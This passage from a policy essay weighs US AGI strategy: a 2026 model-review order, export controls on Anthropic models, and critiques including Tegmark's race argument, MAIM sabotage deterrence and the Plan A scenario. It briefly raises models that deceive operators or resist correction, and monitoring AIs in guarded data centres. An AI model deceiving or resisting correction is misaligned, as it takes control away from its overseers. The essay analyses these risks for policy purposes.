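This lets officials and selected companies look for the flaws a new model might exploit before criminals or foreign agencies can use it, which helps with both malicious mentors and cyber wonder weapons. It also gives the government some of the technical knowledge that the Two Moonshots players wanted. But Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the revision cut the preview window from 90 days to 30, and calls this a minor win for the technology industry. In effect, the White House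 gave up 60 days of possible scrutiny so that models could be released sooner.

The order does less about loss of control because its test measures skill at cyber operations. That skill would make an escaped system more dangerous, but a model could deceive its operators or resist correction without being an exceptional hacker, and the test would not identify such a model.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, using export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advises other companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

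*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links Washington's closer oversight to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The order therefore served the goal of keeping a possible military advantage from rivals, and may have reduced proliferation for a time. But it hindered adoption at home, because American customers also lost access to the models. It also treated citizens of allied countries like citizens of hostile ones, which gives allies a reason to depend less on American AI.

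In late June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, Lutnick explained the decision by saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant better protection against misuse, or something more political.

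The episode is relevant to the argument that an unsure government should restrict first because it can loosen the rules later. Officials loosened the rules after 18 days, but their broader influence over releases grew. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI used to make. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

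By August, officials had also limited the testing framework to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Exempting open models helps adoption and spares their developers a delay, but it also means that releases nobody can recall go unreviewed. If an open model became as capable as the closed ones, the framework would offer the least protection where nonexperts had the easiest access. For the models it covered, review was nominally voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar's newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, that skipping it would be risky.

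The arrangement gives the executive branch considerable discretion. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Discretion lets officials respond quickly to a dangerous model, but also lets them favour or punish particular companies.

The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other foreign governments. Secrecy may make the tests harder to game, but allies who don't know whether they may examine a model cannot plan their defences around it. Rivals have to guess whether Washington is withholding a dangerous product from the public or keeping a military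 advantage.

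## Outside criticism and rival strategies

Few people outside RAND have argued with Mitre and Predd directly. A web search finds papers that cite their five problems but no extended critique of them. For instance, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper only for examples of weapons that advanced AI might make possible. The people who raised the challenges below were mostly arguing with someone else.

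Amadori and colleagues help explain where such challenges come from by sorting expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in dominance expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Believers in extinction expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) and to die out or lose power permanently. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. The five problems draw on all three doctrines, so anyone confident in one of them will think Mitre and Predd spend too much effort on the others.

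The tradeoff claim is harder to refute than the case for hedging. To refute it, a critic would have to show that policies aimed at one problem do no serious damage to the others, or that only one problem matters. A critic of hedging only has to point to a reasonably likely future in which a middling policy ends in disaster.

### If loss of control outweighs everything else

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, four months before Mitre and Predd's paper. He names RAND among the supporters of the strategy he attacks, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. (This is an alliance against Beijing, unlike the entente with Beijing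 that some Two Moonshots players wanted.)

Tegmark calls the resulting contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argues that a Western dash for AGI virtually guarantees a Chinese one, that both sides will then cut corners on safety, and that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. His argument depends on that order of events, not on when AGI arrives. As evidence, he points out that most alignment work has trained models not to say harmful things, which may leave their underlying goals untouched. He also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company claiming to have a secret one, because even the loser of the race would want the winner's AGI to stay under control.

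Tegmark would move ahead quickly with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals, as long as they met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees. Regulators already ask for such guarantees elsewhere. Tegmark cites the requirement that jet engines have a failure rate of less than 0.0001 per cent per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

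An unweighted list can hide the fact that even a small chance of losing control can outweigh the gain from winning the race. Suppose a country gains G if it wins and keeps control, and loses L if control fails, which happens with probability q. Racing then beats a world without AGI only if q is less than G/(G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1 per cent. An official could be far more optimistic than Tegmark and still have to agree with him about racing. Mitre's rubric has no weights, so an official could treat loss of control as one concern in five and find nothing in the rubric to correct that.

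However, the calculation assumes that the alternative to racing is a world without AGI. If China would build AGI anyway, American restraint would remove only part of the danger. A commenter on the essay adds that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as loss of control. The commenter says Amodei estimates a 5 to 25 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, and suspects he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. A guess about someone else's opinion is poor evidence of the actual odds. But if both outcomes would be irreversible catastrophes, a policy that makes one less likely may make the other more likely, and the government again faces a tradeoff.

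Tool AI also raises the other problems. Tegmark himself says that today's military AI is tool AI, so a perfectly controlled tool could still be a wonder weapon. A controllable tool for designing molecules could also help a terrorist.

Tegmark therefore does not dispute the tradeoff claim, and he argues forcefully for one particular tradeoff, between racing for an advantage and keeping control. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar view using game theory. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

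Tegmark's objection is a bigger problem for the hedge. A government that runs a small AGI programme under strict safety rules still helps bring AGI closer, and if Tegmark is right, it will lose along with everyone else. As in the earlier numerical example, the hedge would then fail so badly in one future that it is never the best choice. A hedge could meet his objection only if it included a point at which the government would stop.

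### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Mitre's rubric gives a government no way to restrain a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published it in March 2025. They cite Mitre and Predd and worry about much the same dangers, so their paper is more an alternative than a criticism. They combine nonproliferation, which keeps advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading, with competitiveness and a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

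Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project, because the rival might lose control of the system and endanger that state, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The state could covertly degrade the rival's training runs or physically damage its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance. If it worked, the threat of sabotage alone would guard against both wonder weapons and loss of control, leaving nonproliferation to deal with terrorists.

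Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections and suggested an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's newsletter. The first objection is that the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also use it to block the strike, so states have a reason to hurry.

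Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rested on forces that could survive a first strike, whereas under MAIM each side would be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Critics outside RAND found similar faults. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual requirements for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts the analogy with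 nuclear deterrence.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, so the useful task is to find measures that make those threats less dangerous. This is a good reply to the view that rejecting MAIM removes the danger, but it is less persuasive as a description of how governments have behaved so far. Mazarr observes that American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as building the best model.

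Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress and misuse, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a model that causes harm on its own, and thinks these matter more than a sudden bid for supremacy.

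The parts of Mazarr's plan do not fit together perfectly. He wants to reassure China through transparency, but also suggests hiding and dispersing American AI facilities. His plan also relies on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across different fields, so that no state ever gets a comprehensive advantage. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything, and argues that resilience would absorb some of the shock. Still, his plan looks considerably better if superintelligence arrives gradually than if it arrives suddenly, and Mitre and Predd warn against this kind of dependence.

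The dispute over MAIM supports the claim that AGI policy goals can conflict. RAND's main complaint is that a policy meant to prevent wonder weapons would increase instability, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the impulse to sabotage needs stabilising. It also exposes a gap in the hedging strategy, since a government can choose measures that work acceptably in every future it has imagined and still be unable to influence its rival.

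### Whose security, and whose AGI?

Some critics reject how Mitre and Predd frame the question. One group objects to "AGI realism", the view, popularized by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence is a matter of national security and America must lead. These critics point out that American security differs from international security. A huge American advantage could push other states to combine against the United States, and could unsettle allies who suddenly became dependent on it. If officials treat every advance in AI as a security matter, their rivals may do the same and create the contest the officials feared.

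This criticism is aimed at Aschenbrenner. It applies less to Mitre and Predd, because they list instability among their problems and don't assume that an American lead would solve the rest. But they write for the US government, and their rubric covers only whether American strategy is ready for a Chinese wonder weapon. An Indian or Brazilian official would see an American one much as the Pentagon sees a Chinese one.

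The best reply is that other governments can use the same list from their own point of view. Some of the advice already has support outside the United States. The main finding of *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, which is close to the case for hedging. So the objection adds to the tradeoffs, since a policy that improves American security may worsen another country's.

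The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objected in 2025 to the idea of AGI itself, arguing that it had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so vague and absolute that it took priority over every other aim. In the institute's view, this benefits the companies building AI, because the promise of AGI sustains investment and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. As an example, it cited Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. The institute thinks that warnings of catastrophe also help the industry, by making its products sound all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China.

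It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme in the 1980s, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing Japanese competition, but it failed to meet its own goals. A government that rushes into an AGI programme today could repeat the mistake, and hedging would limit its losses.

Some of the institute's case is out of date. The institute relied on a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it described the models of the time as shallow. Rapid progress since then has made AGI much harder to dismiss as marketing. A danger can also be real even if a company has an interest in talking about it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that today's debate grew out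 of 1990s science fiction, but its ideas could still be correct despite an embarrassing origin.

The criticism about priorities still holds. Besides unemployment, the rubric leaves out AI's effects on the climate and on people subject to automated decisions. A policy that did well on all five problems could do badly on these. If the AI Now Institute is right, Mitre and Predd have missed some tradeoffs. The institute also gives governments a reason to be careful about relying on AI companies to tell them how close and how dangerous AGI is, because those companies gain from a particular answer.

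### Institutions, bottlenecks and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues say that believers in all-powerful superintelligence will ignore the trials and defenders of the status quo will end their analysis there. They would also ask how to make drug testing faster.

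Their argument is aimed at the whole AI debate and develops the position Narayanan and Kapoor took in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. They place many AI chief executives in the same camp as some of the industry's fiercest critics because both groups treat model capabilities as decisive. That camp would presumably include Tegmark.

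Like Mitre, they stress adoption, but they disagree with him about sudden dangers. If organisations always take years to absorb a new technology, a laboratory breakthrough will seldom become a decisive weapon overnight, and a strategy built around wonder weapons will misdirect effort.

This argument is weaker for some weapons than for others. A new kind of submarine needs shipyards and trained crews, but an intelligence agency could use a new model that finds software flaws almost immediately after it is ready. Criminals and terrorists also face fewer bottlenecks than hospitals do, since they have no regulators or procurement rules. Harmful uses could therefore spread faster than beneficial ones.

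Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience as the answer to this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that still work when a dangerous model is in the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. It is also the best candidate for a policy without serious tradeoffs. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better protected whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or a rogue AI.

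Researchers at RAND have also taken up the idea. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes competition in AI partly as a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that recovers quickly from accidents could overtake one with better models. Safety and competitiveness would then often require the same spending.

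If most useful policies were like this, the tradeoff claim would matter much less. But resilience has limits. It follows from Kapoor and colleagues' own theory that institutions that are slow to adopt AI will probably be slow to prepare for it too. Resilience may also not help at all against a superintelligence of the kind Tegmark fears. It is an excellent part of a hedge, and governments should probably do more to build it, but they would still face the choices about speed and access.

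### Options without a destination

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to both *AI 2027* and *Plan A*, makes a different complaint in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks it isn't enough to suggest that governments regulate a little more, regulate a little less or react to events as they come up, because "you need to know what you're aiming for". He is speaking for himself, and about AI policy in general. But his complaint applies to a strategy of keeping options open, which identifies what a government should avoid losing but not what it is trying to reach.

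*Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes one outcome in detail and a route to it through 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. *Plan A* estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country that cheated with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

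From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the middle of the decade, they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. They keep the AIs in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch them, and set them to work on alignment and most other problems. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy.

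The plan involves tradeoffs throughout. Moving too fast risks misaligned AI and social upheaval, but delay makes it more likely that the agreement will collapse, that a cheat's hidden chips will matter, and that better hardware will let ordinary laboratories carry out dangerous training runs. Success could also start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

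*Plan A* also does quite well on Mitre's rubric, since it offers something on each of the five problems. Its weakness is that it depends on so many things going right. It assumes that America will act wisely, although it has China and other countries act in their own interests, and its chip agreement is designed to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. That is sensible hedging within the plan, but if China refused the agreement, the later stages would have little basis.

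The best defence of Mitre and Predd is that people who disagree about which outcome to aim for can still agree on useful preparations. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists measures that make sense to two camps with very different forecasts, including independent audits, transparency from developers, and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself. Kokotajlo's team produced *AI 2027*, so people can evidently want a particular outcome and still value measures that do not depend on choosing one.

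A detailed goal also gives people more to disagree about. In their March 2026 paper, Predd and colleagues proposed the looser goal of human agency within a stable order. Some readers who accept that goal would reject *Plan A* because it gives AI final authority over nuclear weapons. Others would reply that an aligned AI with a veto over nuclear war protects human agency better than any president could.

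Yet Alexander's complaint does weaken the case for hedging, because a government cannot keep every option open. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing data centres, which protects them from attack and preserves the option of competing. But this also makes the chips inside them harder to count, and the agreement in *Plan A* depends on that count. Officials cannot decide how much secrecy to allow without a view on whether such an agreement is worth having.
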